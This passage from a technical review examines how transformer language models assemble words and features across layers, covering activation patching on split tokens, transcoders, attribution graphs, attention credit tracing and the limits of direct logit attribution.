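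For example, they copied an update from the run on "po" + "or" into the run on "err" + "or" and measured how close the result came to the vector for "poor". On average over pairs with the same last fragment, similarity to the successful word was 0.44 without the copy, 0.69 with the attention update copied from layer 1, and 0.91 in the successful run. The copy closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap.

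| Shared fragment | Successful split | Failed split | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by layer 1 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | 53% | at most 28% |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

When the last fragment is the same, the difference between the runs must come from the first fragment, and only attention can carry it to the last position. Layer 1 attention had a larger effect than any other block at any layer. Copying the attention update from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. Patching layer 1 attention closed 6% of the gap on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% on split words on the same measure. For split words, the patch also raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful split.

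Patching blocks in layer 0 had no effect, which shows only that copying the output of that layer's attention heads isn't enough to change the outcome. Busigin and Pinter go too far when they conclude that the last position has received nothing from the first fragment before layer 1, because the heads in layer 0 could have already moved some information there.

Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 produce most of the layer's effect. Copying the output of head 27 closed 17% of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, well above the 24% sum of the separate effects. Almost all of the effect came from the values at the first fragment. Changing the queries, keys or attention weights made little difference, so the heads attend in much the same way in both runs but retrieve different information.

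Most of what the heads add at "or" is specific to "po" but isn't yet a representation of "poor", and later blocks have to use it. The heads' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. At that similarity, only about 0.3% of a vector's squared length lies along the embedding's direction.

### Whether the MLP combines the fragments

In the pairs that share the first fragment, attention writes nearly the same vector in both runs (cosine similarity 0.95), so copying it changes almost nothing. Copying the MLP update from layer 1 closes 53% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that the MLP combines the signal from attention with the fragment already at that position.

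This result alone doesn't show that the effect needs both fragments. The two runs differ in their last fragment, so the copied update includes everything the MLP wrote about "lder", whether or not it depended on "fo". From "lder" alone, a model could narrow the word down to "folder", "holder", "older" and a few others. The MLP update of an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, but this shows only that the effect is specific to the word.

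The pairs that share the last fragment give better evidence. Copying the MLP's layer 2 update closed 28% of the gap in these pairs, and since the last fragment is the same in both runs, that effect must come from the first fragment. But the MLP could still be passing on information about "po" and "or" separately. The decisive test would be the four-case comparison described for "hot" and "dog", with two first fragments and two last fragments.

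Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested whether adding the vectors of a word's fragments approximates the vector of the whole word. They took 3,432 words that can be either one token or two, ran the two fragments through the model separately, and added their vectors. They then applied one rotation to all the sums to align them with the whole-word vectors, and checked whether each sum was closest to the right word. This worked well in Gemma 2 at all depths. In Llama 3 it worked moderately well for the embeddings and hardly at all after that, which fits the idea that Llama builds word vectors by some nonlinear step.

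Embeddings contain information about spelling, so the sum of "li" and "mit" could match "limit" without capturing its meaning. When Peng and colleagues ran both fragments through the model together, the sums also matched well in Llama's middle layers, but by then the last fragment's vector may already represent the whole word.

### Does a smooth response rule out a lookup?

Removing the layer 1 MLP update at the last fragment lowered the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 update had a similar effect, and removing any single update after layer 3 had very little. Busigin and Pinter then multiplied the layer 1 update by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1 and then declined. They argue that because there was no step or threshold, the MLP is not doing a discrete lookup, in which it would find a stored entry that matches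 its input.

This inference is wrong, because they scaled the MLP's *output*. Suppose that the MLP is a perfect lookup table that adds a stored vector $w$ whenever it detects "po" + "or". The rest of the stream is a vector $r$, perpendicular to $w$, and the right answer is $r + w$. If the lengths of $r$ and $w$ are 0.78 and 0.63, the similarity between $r + \alpha w$ and the right answer is:

| Factor $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
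|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The curve is smooth and peaks at 1, even though the lookup inside is all or nothing. A more informative test would scale the attention signal that goes *into* the MLP and measure how the MLP's update changes. A sudden switch would suggest a discrete lookup, but a gradual change wouldn't rule out stored entries, since many neurons could each respond partially to the same word.

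The weights must store the link between "po" + "or" and a lack of money in some form, just as they must store the links between athletes and their sports. Kaplan and colleagues call their inner lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors add up to a word and that more than one layer can supply it. A smooth response would also be compatible with a soft lexicon.

### Longer words and relays

Busigin and Pinter also split single-token words into as many as six fragments and looked for the layer at which copying the whole stream at the last position closes 80% of the gap. When the first fragment differs, that layer is 2 for two fragments, 5 for three and 6 for six. Three-fragment words that differ only in the middle fragment need only three layers, so the differing fragment's distance from the last position matters as well as the number of fragments.

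The middle positions act as *relays*. One layer can move information from the first fragment to the second, and a later layer can move it from there to the last. To test this, Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the streams at the middle positions with those from a failed run. The middle fragments were the same in both runs, so any damage at the last position had to come from information about the first fragment that had passed through the middle. Each position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

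Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% for three fragments and 21% for five. These percentages understate the effect, because even a failed split like "err" + "or" scores 0.48. For five fragments, the combined drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing one position at a time, so the relays can partly compensate for one another. This is direct evidence of the kind of chain that the compositional view requires.

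### Replication in twelve models

Both stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. The speed depended on how a model represents position. With *rotary* encoding, the model rotates queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. With *learned absolute* positions, it adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The table gives the layer, counted from zero, at which copying the stream closes 80% of the gap.

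| Position encoding | Models | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The paper summarizes this as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions. Size, depth, training data and tokenizer don't divide the models in the same way. For example, GPT-J is the fastest model but has the same tokenizer as GPT-2. But no two models differ only in position encoding, so another difference between these families could be the cause.

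Busigin and Pinter suggest, though they haven't tested this, that rotary models can attend to the previous token straight away, while the others have to work out relative position first. But Kamoda and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2, which uses learned absolute positions, already has a head in its first layer that favours nearby fragments of the same word. If the larger GPT-2 models have such heads too, finding the right fragment can't be what delays them.

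### Do artificial splits represent ordinary ones?

All these patching experiments use words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that they can't say whether the same mechanism handles words that are always split, such as rare names and technical terms, where detokenization matters most.

There is reason for doubt, because artificial splits almost never appear in training. A standard tokenizer always divides a given word in the same way. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that chat models perform surprisingly well on randomly split text. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its average performance over 20 benchmarks, although OLMo-2-7B kept only 73%. But versions without chat training replied with garbled text such as "haviin gauests". Zheng and colleagues argue that models can interpret the split text but treat it as full of misspellings.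 "Po" + "or" may therefore activate a typo-repair mechanism that "northeastern" doesn't need.

Kaplan and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this, but it may come from their using a different method for each group. Artificial splits and misspellings both peaked around layer 15, while words that are always split peaked at layers 5–7. The choice of method clearly matters, since Busigin and Pinter, using patching, put the 80% point for artificial splits in the same model at layer 2. Patching finds the layer where the stream contains enough for later layers to finish the word, while Kaplan and colleagues' comparison finds the layer where the stream resembles the word's input embedding.

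Splitting words into single letters departs even further from training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found that three chat models still recovered between 51% and 97% of the original tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Preventing letters of the same word from attending to each other in the first five layers reduced recovery in all three models. This supports the idea that early attention also helps combine words split into more than two fragments. Subtracting the recovered words from the stream lowered accuracy, most of all when the subtraction began in early layers. But the subtraction continued through every remaining layer, so starting earlier also meant interfering with more layers.

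Recovery doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% of the tokens and lost 2 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% and lost 36 points. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, though, Yang and colleagues found that larger models had stronger early recovery and smaller accuracy losses.

There is less evidence for words that are always split, but it supports the same conclusion. The erasure effect and the early peak in attention both come from such words. Kaplan and colleagues also converted the last-fragment vectors of these words into new vocabulary entries for Llama 2-7B. They adjusted the entries with a short training run, keeping the rest of the model fixed. Accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text was 51.9% with the new entries, 52.2% for the original model, and 47.3% when they averaged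 the fragments' embeddings instead. The model can therefore use these vectors as words, as well as repeat them.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found signs that models assemble words gradually in several languages. For example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Using a repetition test like Kaplan and colleagues', they could read "Lay" at the second fragment in the first layer and "Layla" at the last fragment in the fifth. This order is partly inevitable, because the position of "ay" can't access "la". Still, it resembles the relays in artificial splits, and the middle position may be passing on a partly built word. To find out whether the last position uses "Lay" as a unit or reads "L" and "ay" separately, researchers would have to change the vector at the middle position and see how this affects "Layla".

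## Tracing a feature back to the features that built it

Researchers know in advance which parts to look for when they split "poor" into "po" and "or", but not for most features. A dictionary feature for street food might depend on "hot" and "dog", on an earlier mention of a vendor, or on many weak cues at once.

One way to search for a feature's parts is to compare the directions of dictionary features in neighbouring layers. Another is to replace the MLP blocks with sparse substitutes, so that one feature's influence on another becomes a simple product. Some newer methods don't use a dictionary and instead work from the model's weights or trace attribution back through the attention scores.

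### Matching features by direction

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, start from an SAE feature in the residual stream after a layer. They look for the most similar feature in the stream before that layer, in the attention update and in the MLP update, each of which has its own SAE. Similarity here means the cosine between the two features' dictionary directions, so the comparison needs no text. The matches suggest where the feature came from:

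| Match in the stream before the layer | Match in the attention or MLP update | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| strong | weak | carried over ("translated") |
| strong | strong | processed by the block |
| weak | strong | newly created ("newborn") |
| weak | weak | unexplained |

The cut-off between strong and weak differs from layer to layer. Repeating the match through the whole model gives a chain of related features.

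Laptev and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They checked which matched features were active at the same time on four sets of text. After layer 18, fewer features had an active match only in the MLP update, and more had one only in the previous residual stream. This suggests that the last layers create fewer new features.

To test whether the matches are causal, they subtracted a matched feature's contribution from the vector where they had found it and checked whether the target feature switched off at the end of the layer. Removing the closest match switched the target off more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest. Removing a match also had a larger effect when it was the only active match.

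These tests confirm that the direction was present at that place, but not that the model computed one feature from another, because the residual stream carries vectors forward unchanged. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, subtracting 10 units along the first before a layer removes 9.5 units along the second after it, unless a block adds them back. Subtracting a vector from an MLP update works the same way.

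Matching also can't find the parts of a compositional feature. Suppose an MLP block reads a "hot" direction and a "dog" direction and writes a food direction perpendicular to both. The food feature has a strong match in the MLP update and none in the previous stream, so the method correctly labels it as newly created. But its similarity to both the "hot" and "dog" features is 0. To find them, we have to compare what earlier features *write* with what the later feature *reads*.

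### Transcoders and the edge formula

SAEs are poorly suited to this comparison because an ordinary MLP block separates the earlier features from the later ones. An earlier feature affects a later one through thousands of neurons, whose response depends on everything else in the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether it does so on other prompts or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

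They replace the MLP block with a transcoder, which has the same form but many more neurons, only a few of them active at a time:

$$z_f = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_f \cdot x + c_f), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, w_f$$

Each transcoder feature $f$ reads from the direction $r_f$ and writes to the direction $w_f$. Training penalizes both the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real block's output, and the total activation of the features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so using transcoders instead of SAEs doesn't seem to make features harder to understand.

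Now take a feature $g$ in a later layer. It reads the residual stream, which is the sum of everything written so far, and the dot product $r_g \cdot x$ splits over that sum. An earlier feature $f$ at the same position wrote $z_f w_f$, so its share of $g$'s input is

$$E_{f \to g} = z_f\,(w_f \cdot r_g)$$

This is the *edge* from $f$ to $g$. The activation $z_f$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights. If $f$ is at an earlier position $i$ and an attention head moves its vector to position $t$, the edge becomes

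$$E_{f \to g} = z_f\, A_{t,i}\,(r_g \cdot W_{OV}\, w_f)$$

The full edge between two features adds up all the direct routes, including those through several heads in turn.

To keep these formulas linear, the method *freezes* the attention weights and the normalization scales at their values from the original run, as Elhage and colleagues suggested. The example below sets the scales to 1.

Suppose the stream has width 3, and the food feature at "dog" reads $(1, 1, 0)$ with $c = -2$. A "dog" feature at the same position has activation 3 and writes $(0.5, 0, 0.8)$. The dot product is 0.5, so its edge to the food feature is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A "hot" feature at the previous position has activation 2 and writes $(0, 0, 1)$. A head that gives "hot" an attention weight of 0.65 turns this direction into $(0, 1, 0)$, so the edge is 2 × 0.65 × 1 = 1.3. The food feature's activation is ReLU(1.5 + 1.3 −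 2) = 0.8.

Removing "hot" would take away an edge of 1.3, and removing "dog" would take away an edge of 1.5, but either removal would lower the activation by only 0.8. Edges divide up a feature's input before the threshold is applied, so they don't settle how to divide credit for a combination.

### What cross-layer transcoders change

When several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders for each layer represent it as a chain of near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, use a *cross-layer transcoder* to avoid this. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but has a separate write vector for the MLP block there and for every later one. The transcoder predicts the MLP update in layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

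$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell}\; \sum_{f \text{ in layer } k} z_f\, w_f^{(\ell)}$$

The direct edge from $f$ to $g$ now uses the sum of the vectors that $f$ writes before $g$ reads the stream:

$$E_{f \to g} = z_f \Big(\sum_{\ell_f \le \ell < \ell_g} w_f^{(\ell)}\Big) \cdot r_g$$

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of length seven of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1, and the average path from the tokens to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

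The shorter paths in a cross-layer graph are easier to read, but they can misrepresent the order of the model's computation. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it. The number of steps in a cross-layer graph is therefore poor evidence of how many layers the model needs to build a feature.

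### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes the computation behind one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights, normalization scales and MLP updates.
2. They substitute the transcoder's features for the MLP blocks. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the real MLP update and the predicted one as a constant, called an *error node*.
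3. They compute the edges into the chosen output token from the active features, the token embeddings and the error nodes. They do the same for the edges into each feature. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there.
4. They remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

After step 2, the substitute's activations and output exactly match the original model's on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this even if the transcoder is useless, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate.

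To measure influence, they take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up paths of every length. Suppose the food feature supplies 3 of the 4 units going into the score of "stand". "Hot" supplies 1.3 of the 2.8 units going into the food feature, so its influence on "stand" along this path is 0.75 × 0.46, or about 0.35. Because of the absolute values, a feature that pushes against the answer can be as influential as one that supports it.

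The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand into *supernodes*. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

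### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models. One of the clearest graphs in *Circuit Tracing* also shows that model's computation, on the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

The graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a *lookup feature* for that pair of digits, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums of about 92. Both paths then lead to a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the output "95".

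A general sum feature needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide. If a feature's input were just one term for each number, a feature active for 1+4 and 2+3 would also have to be active for 1+3 or 2+4, for the same reason that no linear readout can compute "A and B". The graph is an example of the model building a feature from features that are themselves combinations.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would suggest, so the exact digits may mean little. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened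 the approximate-size path and did not change the last digit.

Part of this agreement is automatic because the researchers also froze attention during the interventions, so the effect on the next group of features comes from the same linear weights as the edge itself. Effects two or more steps later are the real test of the graph, and they matched it well. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically intervened at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look stronger.

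The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a "6 plus 9" feature as "sum ends in 5" because they judged it by the texts that activated it. They could correct this by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but a feature like "street food" has no such complete list of inputs to check.

They also made a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using an 18-layer research model. In the graph, a layer 1 feature already identifies the pair "Michael Jordan", alongside features for other celebrities and some with several unrelated meanings. So this model does seem to have a separate feature for the name, at least in the transcoder's description of it. The paths from "sport" and "Jordan" reach the output largely in parallel, and suppressing one has a comparatively small effect on the other. This fits the earlier account of factual recall as a sum of independent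 contributions.

### How closely the substitute follows the model

A harder test replaces every MLP block and leaves out the error nodes. In the 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, then matched the original's top prediction on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

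The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this transcoder, which averaged 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7%, even with 30 million features and 235 active per token. These errors can compound from layer to layer.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of the influence on an output traces back to tokens through features, rather than ending at error nodes. The share was 61% for one short prompt, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

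The graphs predict nearby effects reasonably well. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute (with error nodes) and in the original model, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Long chains are therefore less trustworthy than single links, which is a problem for the compositional view because it is mainly about long chains.

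A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for a known person suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers instead of declining, a researcher has to suspect that the suppressed features matter and add them to the graph.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the method on GPT-2 small. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. It had 79 active features per token and a token accuracy of 59%, which they consider consistent with Anthropic's results. They chose the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year because earlier work had identified the neurons important for it.

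Many of the most influential features activated just before large numbers, as expected. But one promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could support "62" after "1790". Another contributed only when the starting year was between 06 and 14, and promoted years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire finds such patterns puzzling because they differ from those of the known neurons.

A feature adds $z_f$ times a fixed vector, so changing the starting year can only scale the feature's whole pattern of effects up or down. No single feature can move the boundary between promoted and suppressed years, so "greater than" has to come from many features with different ranges. The graph includes only those that mattered for 1711.

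### Graphs for a concept instead of an output token

These graphs usually start from an output token, but a model can represent a concept without outputting it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) start instead from a *linear probe*, a direction $\theta$ trained to detect a concept such as toxicity. They trace the score $\theta \cdot x$ back through the transcoder's features in the same way as a logit. This more directly addresses how a model builds a feature.

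In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features that appeared only in the output graph changed the token every time but lowered the toxicity score by less than 1. Since the method selects features for their influence on each target, this result mainly confirms that each graph contains features that affect its own target.

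Removing the features shared by both graphs lowered the toxicity score by 66.0, compared with 61.2 for removing the features found only in the toxicity graph. For truthfulness, the drops were 38.9 and 12.0. Much of the mechanism that detects the concept therefore also appears to be involved in choosing the next word, although Palit and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms are separable.

### Why frozen attention hides the reason for a match

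Like the multitoken transcoders, an attribution graph takes its attention weights from the original run and can't show how they were computed. In the "hot dog" example, suppose a feature at "dog" makes the head attend to adjectives, which gives "hot" its score of 2. Without this feature, all five words have a score of 0, and the attention weight on "hot" is 0.2 instead of 0.65. The edge from "hot" falls from 1.3 to 0.4, and the food feature's input becomes 1.5 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.1. The food feature switches off, even though the graph may have no edge to it from the feature that made the head attend to adjectives.

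This gap is serious for induction heads. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Their graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show that the head attended there because "Aunt" came before it, which is the most interesting step for a compositional account. Interventions don't reveal the gap because they use the same frozen attention weights.

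In principle, the attention score can be traced too, because it is a sum of terms that each pair one feature at the destination with one at the source. With about a hundred active features at each position, each head has around 10,000 terms for every pair of positions. Jermyn and colleagues had already struggled to rebuild attention scores from a small number of feature pairs.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) addresses a smaller part of the problem. It multiplies an SAE feature's write direction by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer. This shows whether the feature can change what its position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. It doesn't show which pair of features produced a particular attention weight.

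### Following credit through the attention scores

To trace attention scores, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use the model's own heads and MLP blocks as units instead of dictionary features. Their method, UNPACK, needs only one run of the model. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the chosen token's score, which they call the component's credit.

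When credit reaches a head, UNPACK first divides it among the source positions according to what each supplied to the head's output. It then splits each position's credit equally between the query, the key and the value. The value's part goes to the components that wrote the information the head moved. The key's part goes to those that made the source position match, and the query's part to those that determined what the head was looking for. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum of components $c_k$, so the score (leaving out normalization and the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$) is a sum as well:

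$$(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i) = \sum_k (W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K\, c_{k,i})$$

The same steps then apply to each component that received credit, until all the credit has reached the token embeddings. For "Aunt Sally", the key's share of the credit should lead back to the head that wrote "the previous token was 'Aunt'" at "Sally", a link that the attribution graph leaves out.

Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Researchers had already mapped a circuit of 26 heads for completing such prompts by intervening on the model, and had identified whether some of the heads affected each other's queries, keys or values. For each connection that Chen and colleagues checked, the expected type of head appeared at least 95% of the time, with a median rank of 3 or better. For example, the heads that suppress the repeated name ranked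 first among the inputs to the queries of the heads that copy the answer.

This is good evidence that the method can recover known links, but credit isn't the same as causal effect. The ranking left out the first layer, whose components receive high credit whether or not the prompt contains the task. On matched prompts without the task, the circuit's heads in layers 2–6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared almost as often. Comparing matched prompts is therefore necessary to distinguish components specific to the task from those that receive high credit regardless.

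Splitting credit equally between query, key and value is also a convention, because credit for a combination can be divided in more than one way. Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under other choices. The method's units are whole heads and blocks, so it can identify which component made "Sally" match, but a person still has to work out what information that component wrote.

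### What the weights show without a prompt

One can also look for connections without running the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extends Elhage and colleagues' measure of how strongly two heads compose. It applies the measure to every pair of components in which one could read what the other writes. For two neurons, the measure before any correction for chance is $C$, the absolute cosine between the write direction of one and the read direction of the other. $C$ is therefore the fixed part of the edge formula, without the lengths, the sign or the activation. If the directions are random, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, so a typical $C$ in GPT-2 small is about 0.036.

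Between 70% and 89% of head pairs differed clearly from chance, some because they were strongly coupled and others because their directions overlapped less than chance would predict. Wang found the couplings without using any information about induction, yet the strongest included the known induction circuits. Removing one group of closely coupled heads eliminated 94.7% of GPT-2's copying from context, but this is a weak test because the group contained all five induction heads. More impressively, Wang used the couplings to find a two-dimensional part of the stream whose deletion removed 82–96% of induction ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

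The map shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones the model uses for "hot dog". Ameisen and colleagues computed the direct weights between transcoder features and found that, even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. With so many features in one stream, some write and read directions overlap by accident.

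They filter out such accidental connections by weighting each one by how strongly the two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_f\, z_g]}{\mathbb{E}[z_g]}\,(w_f \cdot r_g)$$

This makes the connections much easier to interpret, but computing the averages requires running the model on text. The filter also misses strong inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero.

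## Dividing the final vector among the layers

An attribution graph divides credit among individual features. A coarser approach is to measure how much each layer contributed to the final vector, or to the score that vector gives a word such as "stand". The final vector is exactly the sum of the embedding and all the updates, but there are several ways to measure a layer's contribution, and they can give different results, even on whether the layer helped.

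### Four ways to measure an update

Let $u$ be an update, $x$ the residual stream just before it, $x_L$ the final vector, and $w$ an output direction, such as the unembedding vector for "stand".

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relative update norm | $\lVert u\rVert / \lVert x\rVert$ | How large is the change compared with what was there? |
| Cosine similarity with the stream | $u\cdot x \,/\, (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert)$ | Does the update point the same way as the stream (near 1), the opposite way (near −1) or in a new direction (near 0)? |
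| Projection share | $u\cdot x_L \,/\, \lVert x_L\rVert^2$ | How much of the final vector, measured along its own direction, comes from the update? |
| Direct logit attribution | $w\cdot u$ | How much does the update itself add to one output score? |

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions. The score of "park" depends on the direction (1, 0) and the score of "stand" on (0, 1). The embedding is (1, 0). One block adds (3, 1), which gives (4, 1), and a later block adds (−2, 1), which gives the final vector (2, 2).

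| | Embedding (1, 0) | Update (3, 1) | Update (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative update norm | – | 3.16 | 0.54 |
| Cosine similarity with the stream | – | 0.95 | −0.76 |
| Projection share | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Added to the score of "stand" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Added to the score of "park" | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The projection shares always sum to 1, but they aren't ordinary fractions of a whole, because they can be negative. The update (−2, 1) has a negative share because it points partly against the final vector. It cancels part of what the others supply, so the update (3, 1) can have a share of 100% even though the embedding's share is also positive. The update (−2, 1) still supplies half of the score for "stand", exactly as much as the update (3, 1) does, so it would be a mistake to conclude from its projection share that the later block works against the result.

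The disagreement arises because a projection share is also a readout. It equals the direct logit attribution for an imaginary output word whose unembedding vector is $x_L/\lVert x_L\rVert^2$, and no real word has that vector. An update that adds the same number to every entry could have a large projection share but no effect on any prediction, because LayerNorm removes it.

Direct logit attribution also depends on the output chosen. In Adhikari's toy model for picking the name that occurs once, one head writes the sum of the two names. This raises the right name's score but adds little to its lead over the wrong name. To explain why a model chose one word over another, it is therefore usually better to project onto the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors.

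Raw lengths from different layers need care because the function a network computes doesn't determine the length of the stream at layer 20 relative to layer 10. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that multiplying the stream at each depth by a different positive number, and adjusting the blocks to match, gives a network that computes the same function, since every block normalizes its input. (The adjusted network needs an extra scaling factor on the residual path, so it isn't quite a standard transformer.) Relative update norms and projection shares stay the same under this rescaling, provided that one measures each update against the rescaled stream.

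### What direct logit attribution leaves out

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) overstates how directly one can interpret a block's output by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, partly because removing one update changes the final normalization scale $s$ and so rescales the others. Methods usually ignore this effect or hold $s$ fixed. For example, *CoRect* (2026) treats the normalization as locally linear to write the final scores as a sum over layers.

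The two-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. With RMSNorm, the final vector (2, 2) has a scale of 2, so the score of "stand" is 1. With the scale held fixed, the update (3, 1) accounts for 0.5 of that. But if we subtract the update from the final vector, we get (−1, 1), which has a scale of 1, and the score of "stand" is still 1, so the update's actual direct effect on the score is zero. Its effect on the gap between the two words is easier to estimate. Attribution with a fixed scale gives a shift of 1 towards "park", which is the right direction but half the actual shift of 2.

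*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this error in GPT-2. It compared each attention head's attribution with its true direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the scores. On average, the two differed by 49% of the true effect's size (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). The error was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, as follows from the algebra.

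An error of that size needn't change conclusions about which components matter. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its attribution analysis with direct effects that take the normalization into account, and the results for the MLP neurons it studied differed only in magnitude. The rankings may not hold for other tasks or models, but this result suggests that the approximation is safer for finding important components than for measuring their importance.

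A more basic limitation is that $w\cdot u$ covers only the direct route from a block to the output. If an attention block brings in "hot" and a later MLP block uses it to build the food feature, the attention block's $w\cdot u$ doesn't include that feature's effect. Later blocks can also undo an update. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studies a four-layer transformer in which certain heads consistently remove the output of earlier heads. Suppose one head adds 3 to a word's score and a later head cancels this by adding −3. Direct logit attribution then shows one head strongly raising the score and the other strongly lowering it, although the pair may be irrelevant to the prediction.

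### BERT's final vector in four terms

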